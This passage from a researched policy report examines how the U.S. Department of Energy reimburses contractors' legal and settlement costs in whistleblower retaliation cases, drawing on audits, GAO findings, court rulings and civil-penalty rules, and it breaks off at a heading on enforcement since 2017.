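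In *Bechtel National, Inc. v. United States* (2019), the Federal Circuit rejected both arguments. It held that the litigation clause did not override the contract's other limits on costs, and that Bechtel's point about risk was a reason to change the contract. Bechtel had dropped its claim that the two employees had little chance of winning, so it lost the $500,000. The case shows that DOE can recover provisional payments after a settlement, though confirming this took three years of argument and litigation.

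DOE applies the *Tecom* ruling only to discrimination that the contract forbids, which oddly means that similar settlements can face different tests. Suppose a laboratory dismisses one technician for complaining of sexual harassment and another for reporting a radiation leak, then settles with both. The stricter test applies to the harassment settlement, but it applies to the leak settlement only if the technician brought the claim under section 4712.

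The court's reasoning might also apply to retaliation against someone who reports a leak. DOE's contracts commit contractors to the Part 708 programme, so such retaliation might therefore breach the contract. Bechtel warned that the *Tecom* test could spread to every alleged breach, but the court said it did not need to decide the question.

### The $600,000 case with a settlement

Suppose the contractor in the earlier example spends $300,000 on its defence, then pays the employee $300,000 to settle just before the Part 708 ruling or, in the section 4712 version, just before the Secretary's decision. The total is still $600,000.

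| The contracting officer's view of the claim | Most DOE can pay: Part 708 | Most DOE can pay: section 4712 |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor probably retaliated | $0 | $0 |
| The contractor probably did not, but the employee had a real chance of winning | $600,000 | $0 |
| The claim had very little likelihood of success | $600,000 | $480,000 |

Under the rules as written, a contractor with a bad case gains nothing by settling. If it lost the Part 708 case and accepted the ruling, the contracting officer could still choose to reimburse its $300,000 in defence costs, but after a settlement the officer must refuse all reimbursement if retaliation seems more likely than not. Because no judge has ruled on that question, the officer has to decide it, with advice from DOE's lawyers and a file that the contractor largely assembles.

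The stricter test can also discourage settlement. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2009) criticized *Tecom* for this, arguing that contractors would have to litigate in the hope of recovering their legal costs. A simple calculation shows how that could happen under section 4712.

Suppose a laboratory has a 30 percent chance of losing. It has already spent $100,000 on lawyers and can settle for another $100,000. If it continues the case, it will spend $200,000 more on lawyers and owe the employee $200,000 if it loses. A contracting officer would probably not call a 30 percent chance "very little", so if the laboratory settled, it would have to pay the full $200,000 itself.

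If the contractor fought the case and lost, it would pay $500,000. If it won, DOE could repay 80 percent of its $300,000 defence, and the contractor would pay the remaining $60,000. With a 70 percent chance of winning, the contractor would pay $192,000 on average, slightly less than the $200,000 cost of settling. DOE would pay another $168,000 on average, bringing their combined average cost to $360,000.

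In the same case under Part 708, DOE could repay the whole settlement. The laboratory would then have good reason to settle but much less reason to limit the amount, so the main check would be DOE's power to refuse permission.

### What auditors found in 46 settlements

Both tests depend on an officer reviewing the settlement. In a February 2016 audit, the DOE Office of Inspector General examined 46 settlements by six contractors at two selected sites from fiscal years 2009 to 2013. For 36 of them, or 78 percent, DOE had no documented evidence that anyone had checked whether the costs were allowable. DOE had reimbursed more than $62 million for those 36.

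| Settlements without a documented review | Number | DOE reimbursed |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower complaints | 3 | More than $1.8 million |
| Discrimination | 7 | More than $1.1 million |
| Other matters, such as union grievances, contract law and intellectual property | 26 | Almost $59 million |

Whistleblower cases therefore accounted for about 3 percent of the money. Accounts of the audit often leave this unclear. *Why is DOE Still Funding Fights against Whistleblowers?*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), cited the $62 million while discussing contractors that had discriminated or retaliated, and described the whole sum as legal fees, though much of it was settlement payments. ExchangeMonitor's *DOE Reimbursing Contractors for Questionable Legal Costs* (2016) also reported the total without the whistleblower share.

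POGO added that only ten of the 46 cases had received the review that DOE policy required. But DOE had no policy requiring a review of the 26 other settlements, an omission the auditors criticised. The clearest breach of an existing rule was in the three whistleblower cases, because DOE's cost principle had long required a decision on each one.

Those three cases are more concerning than their cost suggests. In at least one, an employee who had won a retaliation judgment and damages against a contractor was later refused another job at a DOE site, partly because of the earlier complaint. Two of the three had settled as far back as 2010, and DOE had still not reviewed them when the auditors arrived.

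A missing review does not prove that DOE should have refused to pay. DOE's lawyers told the auditors that officials sometimes considered reimbursement while the contractor was negotiating, so a second review would duplicate the work. The auditors agreed that one review could be enough if officials had all the facts. But they also found that contracting officers had often told contractors that permission to settle was not a decision on reimbursing the costs, which suggests that in many cases nobody had made that decision.

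Officials' reviews of ten cases helped DOE avoid more than $1 million in costs. Five of those reviews took place after the settlement and led DOE to refuse to reimburse $278,000. All ten cases came from one field office, so they are a poor guide to what DOE might have saved on the other 36. The auditors chose the two sites by judgement, so the 78 percent is not an estimate for DOE as a whole.

The Inspector General had already raised the problem in a September 2009 audit, which found that DOE had repaid legal costs connected to fines, paid law firms for work outside their agreed terms, and approved settlements without the required reviews. By 2016, DOE had fixed the first two weaknesses. In another report a month after the follow-up audit, the DOE Office of Inspector General (2016) noted that DOE's managers had closed the 2009 audit's recommendations while the department was still paying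 for settlements without documented reviews.

DOE accepted the 2016 recommendations and issued the guide on settlements that September. The guide requires officers to document every decision on settlement costs, whatever the case is about. An officer can decide on reimbursement at the same time as DOE's lawyers approve the settlement, unless the lawyers suspect that the contractor has not disclosed everything it knows. If the officer decides then, DOE normally needs no further review unless new information appears.

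The guide's written instructions address the main criticism. The auditors had also asked for expected timeframes, but the guide includes only an instruction to act "expeditiously". The 46 settlements predate both the guide and the 2016 letter, so a new audit would be needed to establish whether officers now follow these documents.

### The Tamosaitis settlement

The best-known settlement at a DOE site involved Walter Tamosaitis, a Hanford manager for URS, a subcontractor to Bechtel. His complaint led the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to investigate the waste treatment plant. URS removed him from the project in July 2010 and laid him off in 2013. His lawyer said he had no meaningful work for 15 months after his removal.

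URS agreed in August 2015 to pay Tamosaitis $4.1 million, almost a year before a jury was due to hear the case, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Hanford Whistleblower Agrees to $4.1 Million Settlement* (2015). AECOM, which had bought URS, said it was settling "to avoid the cost and distraction of litigation" and strongly denied retaliation. The construction magazine ENR reported that the sum included back wages and about $1.1 million for emotional distress, and that Tamosaitis could return to URS. He had also sued Bechtel, which denied retaliating, but a court dismissed that case.

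DOE had been paying for the contractors' defence long before then. By July 2014 it had reimbursed them more than $3 million in legal costs over the Hanford whistleblowers, according to *URS May Seek Up to $650,000 From DOE for Executive Testimony* (Nartker, 2014). The total included costs from Tamosaitis's case and from one brought by another URS employee, Donna Busche.

It is unclear whether DOE reimbursed any of the $4.1 million. URS paid the settlement, but a subcontractor can sometimes pass its costs up to DOE. Eight months after the settlement, Senator Edward Markey was still asking DOE what reimbursement the contractors had requested for it and the related legal fees.

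If URS did ask for reimbursement, its denial of retaliation would not have been enough to decide the request. The case had not gone to trial, so the officer would have had to judge from the evidence whether URS retaliated. At the time of the settlement, DOE's cost principle required a decision on the facts of the case but didn't specify how strong the evidence had to be to refuse reimbursement. The "more likely than not" test came a year later.

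Around the time of the Tamosaitis settlement, Labor Department investigators found that whistleblowing by another Hanford worker, Walter Ford, had contributed to Bechtel's decision to lay him off from the same plant in 2011. They ordered Bechtel to pay him $25,000 plus several months' back pay. Bechtel disagreed and had 30 days to object. A contractor that settled at that stage, before the bar on reimbursement began, could still ask DOE to pay its costs, but the officer would have an official finding of retaliation to weigh.

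### What senators asked and how DOE answered

Senator Claire McCaskill challenged the payments while the Tamosaitis case was ongoing, telling Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz that DOE might be encouraging contractors to prolong litigation by paying for it. According to the Associated Press' *APNewsBreak*, DOE replied publicly that the payments were lawful because federal rules let it provisionally reimburse legal expenses case by case. The reply was correct but did not address her concern about incentives.

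In April 2016, after the Inspector General's audit, Markey wrote to Moniz, arguing that contractors have little reason to prevent misconduct if they do not expect it to cost them money. That passage of the letter appears in *Senators say DOE may have reimbursed contractor for fighting whistleblower claims* (2018), on LLNL The True Story, an anonymous blog about Livermore. POGO reported that he asked how DOE would review the 36 settlements and recover any money it should not have paid. He also asked about specific whistleblowers, including Tamosaitis and Busche.

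DOE does not appear to have published a reply. It issued the acquisition letter with the two settlement tests in August and the settlement guide in September. Both documents covered future decisions and did not describe what DOE had done about the 36 settlements.

That September, Markey backed a bill to toughen penalties for retaliation and stop taxpayers from covering contractors' legal costs. In a statement from Senator Wyden's office (2016), he repeated his criticism that DOE had "indiscriminately reimbursed contractors for their legal fees, even though the law limits such awards". The statute he had sponsored in 2005 limits payments only after a contractor loses. The limits for settlements came from the cost rules, which the audit had shown DOE did not always apply.

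In February 2018, McCaskill and Senator Ron Wyden asked whether the National Nuclear Security Administration had improperly reimbursed the company running Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for $24 million in legal costs from six whistleblower cases, according to ExchangeMonitor (2018). The figure came from records an unidentified whistleblower had given the senators. Several of the cases were still open, so at least part of the reimbursement may have been provisional.

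## What GAO reported in 2016 about legal help and legal costs

The cost rules leave so much to contracting officers' discretion that they do not show how often DOE pays. GAO's 2016 audit found that DOE generally reimbursed contractors for their lawyers and settlements, usually while the case was still open. In a small sample of cases, most employees had no lawyer. GAO did not calculate what the reimbursements cost, and none of its six recommendations concerns reimbursement.

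### Who asked for the audit and how GAO did it

Senators Claire McCaskill, Edward Markey and Ron Wyden requested the audit in 2014 to find out whether contractor employees could raise concerns without fear of retaliation, according to the Project on Government Oversight's *GAO Report Confirms DOE has Failed to Protect Whistleblowers*. GAO's report, *Department of Energy: Whistleblower Protections Need Strengthening* (GAO-16-618), is dated 11 July 2016.

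GAO divided the request into three questions: how DOE measures openness at its sites, what limits the routes for complaints, and whether DOE holds contractors accountable. GAO discussed legal costs under the second question, as one of several difficulties that employees face.

The auditors read 87 Part 708 case files from fiscal years 2009 to 2014, taken from the ten sites with the largest budgets that had received at least one such complaint. GAO warned that the results could not be generalised to all DOE sites. A contractor at a smaller site might, for example, have fewer lawyers and less experience with these cases.

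The auditors also visited Hanford, Los Alamos and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Each had a budget of around $2 billion, and together they had about a third of DOE's most hazardous nuclear facilities. The auditors asked DOE's lawyers and contract officials at these sites and at headquarters how they monitored and reimbursed contractors' legal costs, and interviewed staff from ten contractors.

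The case files are now old. DOE changed the procedure in its *Revisions to the DOE Contractor Employee Protection Program* (2019), so some of the problems in the files may have eased.

### What DOE paid for

GAO found that contractors' attorney fees and settlement costs are "generally reimbursable expenses paid by DOE" (p. 31), while an employee who hires a lawyer may have to pay the fees herself. Officials told GAO that they reimbursed contractors provisionally in most cases.

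GAO based this finding on the cost rules and on interviews. It did not describe checking invoices or counting payments, so "most cases" is the officials' estimate. The finding describes practice before DOE tightened its instructions in August 2016.

One contractor, Savannah River Nuclear Solutions, told the Center for Public Integrity (2016) that it was paying for its own defence against a retaliation claim. Sandra Black ran its employee concerns programme until the company dismissed her in 2015. She alleged that it did so partly because she had cooperated with GAO's auditors, which the company denied. The company's spokeswoman did not say whether it would ask DOE for the money later.

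DOE did not always get access to the evidence when it paid for contractors' lawyers. In 2014 the Secretary's office asked the Inspector General to review the dismissal of Donna Busche, a Hanford whistleblower whose case had already cost DOE money. On the advice of outside lawyers, two contractors withheld several thousand emails and other documents, mostly by claiming legal privilege, although their contracts required them to produce even privileged documents for government audits. According to GAO, the Inspector General could not reach a conclusion about the dismissal, and DOE officials decided that a subpoena was unlikely to succeed.

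### Who had a lawyer

GAO drew a random sample of 30 cases with complete files and looked at who had prepared the papers on each side.

| | Lawyer involved | No sign of a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | 8 | 22 |
| Contractor | 26 | 4 |

Therefore, in at least 18 of the 30 cases, an employee who apparently had no lawyer faced a response prepared by a lawyer. The contractor's lawyer might be in-house or from an outside firm. All ten contractors that GAO interviewed used lawyers to manage Part 708 cases.

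Lawyers could also appear before a case formally began. At one site, a contractor brought its general counsel to informal mediation meetings. The DOE official who ran the site's employee concerns programme thought this might intimidate employees.

The sample is too small to represent all Part 708 cases, and the auditors would have missed a lawyer who advised an employee privately. GAO also did not compare the results of the eight employees who had lawyers with those of the 22 who seemed not to. Even if the eight had done better, the reason might be that lawyers prefer strong cases.

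An employee who brings a Part 708 case without a lawyer has to write a complaint, file motions and argue before a judge, and has few places to get help. Under DOE's guidance, staff in its employee concerns programme are not expected to advise on legal remedies, beyond pointing out that certain laws may apply. The Office of Hearings and Appeals told GAO that it could not properly take one party's side because it was the neutral decision-maker.

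### Two complaints that failed

GAO gave two examples of employees who may have lost because of how they presented their cases.

In the first case, the office dismissed the complaint because an investigator found it too vague to describe a protected disclosure. The employee appealed with more detail but lost again, because the new account seemed to recast her story and did not match her original testimony. A lawyer would probably have included the detail in the first filing, but her two accounts may also have conflicted, which a lawyer could not have fixed.

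The second employee had reported that a contractor allowed changes to classified drawings of nuclear weapons without an approved change notice. The office dismissed his appeal, holding that even if his allegations were true, he could not plausibly claim to have reasonably believed that he was revealing fraud, gross mismanagement or a substantial violation of a rule. DOE's Inspector General later confirmed that the contractor had allowed the changes.

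The office had already assumed that the facts were true and rejected the argument that they met the legal definition, so the Inspector General's finding does not prove that the office was wrong. A lawyer might have made that argument better by citing the weapons agency's standards, which bar anyone from altering an approved drawing without a proper change order, and explaining why breaking them was serious. GAO said only that the employee may not have framed his argument as effectively as possible. The Inspector General's finding concerned the drawings and did not settle whether the contractor had retaliated.

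### A route that might not need a lawyer

GAO thought some employees might do better under section 4712, which was then still a pilot. The Inspector General's officials said employees would not need a lawyer, because investigators would spend enough time with them to identify the disclosure and the alleged retaliation. When GAO finished its audit, the Inspector General had received one complaint, in March 2016, and had not finished investigating it, so the officials' claim was untested.

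Section 4712 is also more forgiving in other ways:

- An employee has three years to complain, compared with 90 days under Part 708. GAO found a case that failed because the employee missed the 90-day limit but would have met the longer one.
- The employee has to report what she reasonably believes is a violation of a law, rule or regulation. Part 708 requires a "substantial" violation, so the man who reported the weapons drawings might have had an easier case.
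- The law specifically protects disclosures to GAO, courts and the Justice Department, which Part 708 did not.
- If DOE denies a remedy or takes more than 210 days, the employee can generally sue the contractor and have a jury trial.

Many employees could not use this route in 2016. It applied to existing contracts only if DOE added a clause, which the law required DOE to make its "best efforts" to do whenever it made a major change to a contract. DOE told GAO that it had added the clause to 19 of its 22 management and operating contracts, but it could not give the status of at least 19 other main contracts. Six of the ten contractors at the three sites GAO visited had not adopted the clause, including all five at Hanford. Those six employed over 8,000 people. Since 2013, DOE had amended at least five of the six contracts for other reasons without adding the clause.

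Those gaps also affected who paid, because contractors face the stricter cost rule only in section 4712 cases.

DOE officials told GAO that the pilot added little because the Part 708 programme was already robust. GAO replied that it was unclear how the officials knew this, since DOE had not evaluated either programme.

### Whether contingency fees close the gap

A DOE official said that most lawyers take whistleblower cases for a contingency fee, a share of whatever the employee wins. If so, an employee can hire a lawyer without paying upfront. GAO did not investigate how common this is, but responded that in at least some cases the employee still pays the lawyer, because the fee comes out of the award.

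The sample also raises doubts about the official's point. Of the 30 employees, 22 seemed to have no lawyer, which would be odd if contingency fees were easy to get, although some may not have wanted one. The fee depends on the size of the award, which can be small. A lawyer taking a one-third share would have earned about $8,300 from the $25,000 that investigators awarded the Hanford worker Walter Ford, plus a share of his back pay, for a case that could run for years. The contractor's outside lawyers can bill whether they win or lose.

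An employee who wins under Part 708 can also ask the judge to make the contractor pay her legal expenses. But GAO found that DOE did not have to order any particular remedy and that the employee could not enforce an order if the contractor ignored it. In 1998 a federal court dismissed a worker's suit to make DOE enforce a $300,000 award for retaliation. The court called the programme "a mere milquetoast of a regulation". DOE rewrote the rule the next year, but employees still could not force the department to act. The risk of not being paid even after a win gives lawyers another reason to decline these cases.

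### The six recommendations

| GAO asked DOE to | DOE's reply in 2016 | Current status |
|---|---|---|
| Have an independent third party regularly measure whether contractor employees are willing to raise concerns | Agreed | Open, partly addressed |
| Make employee concerns programmes more independent, and clarify when DOE can pass a concern back to the contractor | Agreed | Implemented |
| Evaluate the section 4712 pilot and whether it would solve problems with Part 708 | Disagreed | Closed, not implemented |
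| Speed up a rule making retaliation over nuclear safety a nuclear safety violation | Agreed | Implemented |
| Routinely collect proven cases of retaliation from the Labor Department and other sources, and take enforcement action | Agreed | Implemented |
| Define what counts as evidence of a chilled work environment and how DOE should hold contractors responsible | Agreed | Implemented |

The statuses of the recommendations come from GAO's page on the audit. Three of the recommendations deal with holding contractors accountable, partly because DOE had issued only two notices of violation for retaliation in 20 years.

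The third recommendation came closest to addressing the problem of employees without lawyers. DOE objected that it had no authority to evaluate its Inspector General. GAO answered that adding the clause to contracts was DOE's job. The Office of Hearings and Appeals later reviewed three of the four points GAO had listed, but did not determine which contractors had not adopted the pilot or why. As of March 2021, DOE had no plans to do more.

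GAO did not endorse DOE's reimbursement of contractors' legal costs, but it also did not recommend ending or changing it, limiting what contractors spend on lawyers, or giving employees legal help. Its conclusions do not mention legal costs. GAO did not explain why, though the senators had asked about fear of retaliation, and contract costs were a side issue. DOE could carry out all six recommendations without changing who pays.

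### How much DOE has spent on contractors' lawyers

Earlier GAO reviews totaled contractors' legal costs, but only for all types of case combined. *Managing DOE* (1994) reported that DOE spent about $40 million on its contractors' outside litigation in 1992, though the department could not determine the exact total. *Managing DOE* (1996) reported a cost of over $25 million for fiscal year 1995.

Two later reviews also counted the costs that contractors paid with their own money. Representative Jim Gibbons asked for the first, GAO's *Department of Energy* (2002), because he was concerned that the government might be subsidising contractors that broke the law. Markey, then in the House, asked for the second, GAO's *Department of Energy* (2003).

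| | October 1994 to June 2001 | October 1997 to March 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| DOE reimbursed | $292.0 million | $330.5 million |
| Contractors paid themselves | $13.0 million | About $12 million |
| All cases | 2,116 | 1,895 |
| Whistleblower cases | 129 | 100 |

The periods overlap by nearly four years, so the totals cannot be added together. DOE paid about 96 percent of the recorded cost in both. It could still have recovered some of its payments, since $196.5 million of the later total was for unfinished cases. A DOE lawyer said contractors may have left out several million dollars of their own spending.

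DOE could refuse to pay when a contractor's managerial personnel were seriously at fault, but GAO found only one case in which a contractor had paid everything for that reason. The contracts it reviewed counted only 10 to 41 people as managerial personnel.

Neither review gave a separate cost for whistleblower cases, which made up 5 or 6 percent of all cases. Multiplying the total cost by that percentage would not give a reliable estimate, because a few very large cases dominate the spending. Two class actions, one against Rockwell and Dow and one over DuPont's work at Hanford, cost DOE $44.8 million in the earlier period. One discrimination case accounted for almost a third of the $53 million that DOE spent on 381 equal employment cases.

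GAO gave the cost of one whistleblower case, *Bott v. Rockwell*. DOE reimbursed $69,232 in litigation costs and a $309,077 judgment. Congress had not yet passed the 2005 limit on reimbursement, which might not have applied to the judgment anyway.

Markey had already proposed that limit when the 2003 figures came out. Stan Soloway, who led a contractors' trade association, defended case-by-case reimbursement in Government Executive's *Energy bill provision would limit coverage of contractors’ legal expenses* (2004). He argued that the government's own requirements sometimes force a contractor to dismiss an employee, and that the contractor should not then have to pay for the lawsuit, even if it loses.

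The 2016 audit did not update these totals. The later figures, such as the $1.8 million DOE spent on three whistleblower settlements without a documented review, cover only particular groups of cases. So there is no reliable total for what DOE has spent defending contractors against whistleblowers.

### How often employees win

GAO did not report how many of the 87 complaints succeeded. DOE's Office of Hearings and Appeals publishes the number of employees with Part 708 cases each year, but its report for fiscal year 2023 gives neither their success rate nor the share who had lawyers. There were 6 such employees in fiscal year 2019, 13 in 2020, 4 in 2021, 7 in 2022 and 4 in 2023, according to the Department of Energy (2024). The office also received 144 security clearance cases in fiscal year 2023.

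These figures cannot show whether complaints have become less common since GAO's audit, because GAO counted complaints that employees filed at ten sites, including some that may never have reached the office.

The Department of Energy also posts summaries of individual decisions, and the employee lost in many of the recent ones. For example, an administrative judge denied Leslie Smith's complaint in February 2021, and the office denied an appeal in the case that April. The office denied Richard Starr's appeal in December 2021.

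A list of decisions is a poor guide to how often employees succeed, however, because those with strong claims may settle before a judge rules. GAO found that of the 1,672 lawsuits of all types against DOE contractors that closed between October 1994 and June 2001, 868 ended in a settlement and only 140 in a judgment. DOE did not track how many retaliation cases its contractors settled. GAO tried to count them at the three sites it visited but could not verify that the information it received was complete or accurate.

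## Civil penalties for retaliation

DOE can also fine a contractor for retaliating against an employee. The contractor normally has to pay this fine, or civil penalty, from its own money, even if DOE has reimbursed its legal costs. But DOE has seldom used this power. In the 20 years before GAO's 2016 audit, it proposed two fines totaling $96,250. In 2013 it decided it had no authority to fine contractors for retaliation over nuclear safety, and it regained that authority only in 2017.

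### How a fine works

In the Price-Anderson Amendments Act of 1988, Congress let DOE fine contractors that the government indemnifies for nuclear accidents, along with their subcontractors and suppliers, if they break a DOE rule, regulation or order related to nuclear safety. 10 CFR Part 820, *Procedural Rules for DOE Nuclear Activities* (1993), sets out the procedure.

Since February 2007, DOE has been able to impose fines under a separate worker safety rule, Part 851 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Worker Safety and Health Program* (2006). The rule requires contractors to let workers, without reprisal, report hazards and refuse tasks they reasonably believe pose an imminent risk of serious harm.

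In a nuclear safety case, DOE's Office of Enforcement investigates and normally meets the contractor in private. If it believes the contractor broke a rule, it issues a preliminary notice of violation, which can propose a fine. The contractor has 30 days to reply. It can accept the notice and pay, which ends the case, or argue that the notice is wrong or the fine too high. If DOE then issues a final notice with a fine, the contractor can pay, ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, or go to federal court.

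The maximum fine in July 2026 was $262,614 per violation for nuclear safety and $121,876 for worker safety. Each day a violation continues counts as a new violation. For nuclear safety, DOE sets the starting amount by severity. The last column compares that amount with the $3 million annual fee of the hypothetical laboratory from earlier sections.

| Severity level | What it covers | Starting fine for one day | Share of the fee |
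|---|---|---|---|
| I | Harm to safety, or a high potential for it | $262,614 | 8.8% |
| II | Serious carelessness that could lead to harm | $131,307 | 4.4% |
| III | Less serious, but more than a minor concern | $26,261 | 0.9% |

DOE normally proposes a fine at Level III only if the contractor failed to fix a similar violation earlier.

These levels fit physical hazards, such as a leaking valve, better than a dismissal, so for retaliation DOE also considers how egregious the conduct was, how senior the managers were and whether the contractor cooperated when the employee sought a remedy. DOE can reduce the starting amount by up to half if the contractor found the violation itself and reported it promptly, and by up to another half for thorough corrective action. Together, these reductions can eliminate the penalty.

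Because fines for a continuing violation are counted daily, a fine could be much higher if DOE argued that an unlawful dismissal continues until the employee gets the job back. A month's delay at Level II would then cost about $3.9 million, more than the hypothetical laboratory's whole fee. The regulations do not specify whether a dismissal counts as a continuing violation, and the fines DOE has proposed are far smaller.

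### Whether DOE can repay the fine

Under the FAR's cost principle on fines and penalties, a contractor cannot charge a fine to its contract unless the violation resulted from following the contract's specific terms or the contracting officer's written instructions. The contractor therefore generally pays even a small fine itself, whereas DOE may repay its legal bills in full.

A fine can also cost a contractor more than its face value, because it can stop DOE from reimbursing the contractor's legal costs in a section 4712 case that ended without an order. In the earlier example of a $600,000 defence, a $26,000 fine could cost the contractor another $480,000. This should be rare, because DOE's policy is generally not to fine a contractor after a final decision that it did not retaliate.

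### Nonprofit laboratory operators

For many years DOE could not fine some of its most important contractors, because the 1988 law exempted seven organisations, along with their subcontractors and suppliers, for work at particular laboratories. The University of California was exempt at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley, and the University of Chicago at Argonne. Most of the seven were universities or research bodies, but the telephone company AT&T was also exempt, for its work at Sandia National Laboratories.

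According to the Department of Energy's *Procedural Rules for DOE Nuclear Activities*, Congress let DOE decide whether to cancel fines automatically for other nonprofit educational institutions, and DOE chose to do so. It still intended to send the exempt organisations notices of violation where appropriate, so that they would have to answer publicly for the violation even though they paid no fine.

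The exemptions do not cover contracts signed on or after 8 August 2005, the date from which Congress also restricted reimbursement after an adverse determination. DOE can now fine nonprofit operators for nuclear safety violations, but the total cannot exceed the fees it paid them in the fiscal year of the violation. Part 851 sets a similar cap on combined fines and fee reductions for the organisations named in the 1988 law.

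DOE could therefore fine a nonprofit with a $3 million fee up to $3 million, but it could not fine a nonprofit that accepted no fee. Commercial contractors have no such cap, although DOE does not aim to put contractors out of business with fines.

### Two fines and a letter in 20 years

GAO found that DOE had used its enforcement powers against retaliation three times in the 20 years before the 2016 audit.

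| Year | Contractor | What DOE did | Proposed fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Westinghouse Savannah River Company | Enforcement letter | None |
| 2005 | Safety and Ecology Corporation | Preliminary notice of violation | $55,000 |
| 2008 | Bechtel National | Preliminary notice of violation | $41,250 |

The 2004 case began when Westinghouse reported itself. It had dismissed an employee who raised safety issues and procedural violations, although the Savannah River Site had other jobs open in his field. He got his job back after an employee concerns investigation. DOE's *Enforcement Letter Addressing Employee Reprisal* (2004), sent to the company, describes the case. An enforcement letter carries no fine and does not count as an enforcement action. DOE sends one when it decides not to pursue a violation formally, and it listed this letter among its cases of enforcement discretion.

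The Department of Energy's *Preliminary Notice of Violation and Proposed Civil Penalty* (2005) concerned retaliation at DOE's Portsmouth site in Ohio. In the covering letter, DOE told the company's president that it had designated Part 708 as a nuclear safety regulation and could therefore enforce it with fines. It relied on a notice it had published in 1999. DOE abandoned that position eight years after sending the letter.

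The 2008 notice went to Bechtel, which was then building the waste treatment plant at Hanford. DOE's Office of Hearings and Appeals had found that the company retaliated against an employee for his protected disclosures. According to DOE, his safety concerns had already contributed to a separate notice of violation in October 2007. DOE set the fine at $41,250 after giving Bechtel credit for starting programmes to encourage employees to raise safety concerns and for training its managers. The fine is exactly three-quarters of the 2005 one, so DOE may have started from the same amount and taken off a quarter. Despite these programmes, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board reported a chilled atmosphere at the plant in 2011.

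DOE reimbursed contractors more than $1.8 million for three whistleblower settlements for which its Inspector General found no documented review. That was almost 19 times as much as the two proposed fines.

The exemption for the seven organisations may explain part of this record. Until newer contracts replaced the old ones, it covered the University of California's work at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, two of the three laboratories that design nuclear weapons. But DOE could still have sent the exempt organisations notices of violation without fines, and GAO found no such notice for retaliation.

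DOE also rarely learned of cases that it could pursue. GAO reported that contractors had disclosed their own retaliation only three times through DOE's tracking system for safety violations. All three reports came from the Savannah River Site. At least two began as concerns raised with the same manager of the contractor's employee concerns programme, whom the contractor dismissed in 2015. DOE could not tell from the reports alone whether Savannah River had more retaliation than other sites or had someone who took complaints seriously.

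DOE's enforcement officials had not routinely asked the Labor Department for its findings either, and they did not know of any cases in state or federal court. The Labor Department's 2015 finding against Bechtel over Walter Ford, the laid-off Hanford worker, may never have become final, but DOE's enforcement staff had no regular way to follow such a case. The Labor Department had only recently agreed to send them quarterly updates.

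### Why DOE decided in 2013 that it could not enforce its own policy

In May 1992, DOE announced that it would treat the ban on retaliation as a nuclear safety requirement if the employee had raised a nuclear safety issue. It took the same position in a policy statement attached to Part 820. But while revising its enforcement guidance in 2013, DOE concluded that it could not fine anyone on the basis of a policy statement. Its officials told GAO that the department first had to publish a proposal, invite comments, and put the wording into a regulation.

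The 1988 law allows fines for breaking any regulation related to nuclear safety. DOE could reasonably have continued to argue, as it did in 2005, that Part 708, the existing regulation against retaliation, met this description when an employee was punished for reporting a nuclear hazard. A contractor could have answered that Part 708 also covers fraud and mismanagement, and that the definition of a nuclear safety requirement in Part 820 did not mention Part 708.

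GAO criticised how DOE handled the change. Officials did not explain why they had considered the policy enforceable in 2005 and 2008 but not in 2013. The policy contained no warning that DOE could not enforce the passage on retaliation, and readers would have had difficulty finding this out. A lawyer might have noticed that the introduction described the whole document as general guidance and not a regulation, but a technician deciding whether to report a problem probably would not have.

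DOE told GAO in August 2015 that it had started work on a new regulation, but it did not announce this publicly until May 2016, more than a month after GAO had asked it to check the facts for the audit. DOE aimed to publish a proposed rule in December 2017. GAO warned that a final rule could take years and recommended that DOE move faster.

DOE could still fine contractors for retaliation over worker safety throughout this period, because Part 851 did not have the same problem. But the maximum fine for worker safety violations is less than half that for nuclear safety violations, and retaliation over a purely nuclear issue might not have qualified under Part 851.

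### The rule that took effect in 2017

DOE published its proposal in August 2016, a month after GAO's report and 16 months ahead of its target. The final version, the Department of Energy's *Procedural Rules for DOE Nuclear Activities* (2016), followed on 27 December. It added Part 708's ban on retaliation to the list of nuclear safety requirements, "to the extent that subject activities concern nuclear safety". DOE called this a clarification of its powers, although it had concluded in 2013 that it lacked them.

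The rule took effect on 26 January 2017, but five days later DOE suspended it until 21 March (*Procedural Rules for DOE Nuclear Activities*, 2017) because the new administration had ordered agencies to postpone recent regulations for review. The provisions were still in the Code of Federal Regulations in July 2026.

Under the rule, DOE has to wait for other proceedings:

- It cannot investigate or act on an alleged act of retaliation for the first 180 days, by which time the normal deadlines for complaining under Part 708 or to the Labor Department have passed.
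- If the employee starts a case in any agency or court, DOE has to suspend its own until the case and all appeals are over. It cannot even issue a subpoena or an enforcement letter about the retaliation in the meantime.
- DOE can resume 60 days after a final decision that the contractor retaliated. It can also resume if the case ended on procedural grounds, such as a missed deadline, without a finding that there was no retaliation.

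Suppose a contractor dismisses a technician in January for reporting a faulty radiation alarm, and she files a Part 708 complaint in March. If she wins a year later and the contractor spends another year on appeals, DOE cannot begin its enforcement case until more than two years after the dismissal. If the faulty alarm broke another safety rule, DOE can act on that violation without waiting for the retaliation case to end.

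The delay spares a contractor from defending itself against DOE and the employee at the same time, prevents conflicting findings, and lets DOE use the evidence from the employee's case. But a manager who retaliates may have changed jobs long before the company pays a fine.

DOE received four comments on its proposal. One commenter wanted DOE to assume that no retaliation had occurred unless an employee complained. DOE refused because employees may have many reasons not to complain, and it kept the right to investigate without a complaint. Another commenter argued that a fine would punish a contractor twice if the Labor Department had already ordered a remedy. DOE replied that reinstatement and back pay compensate the employee, while a fine holds the contractor accountable and deters future retaliation.

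DOE did not expect the rule to lead to more enforcement. It based that expectation on past numbers of proven cases of retaliation over nuclear safety. Those numbers were a poor guide because DOE did not routinely collect findings from the Labor Department or the courts, as GAO had just reported.

DOE later changed its internal procedure to address that gap. According to GAO, its enforcement director must now ensure that staff review employees' complaints to the Labor Department under the Energy Reorganization Act every quarter. Staff must also search an online legal research service for court decisions. They then consider whether to act on the retaliation and on the safety problem behind it. The review includes complaints that have not led to a ruling, so it could alert DOE to a case before the parties settle.

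### Enforcement since 2017

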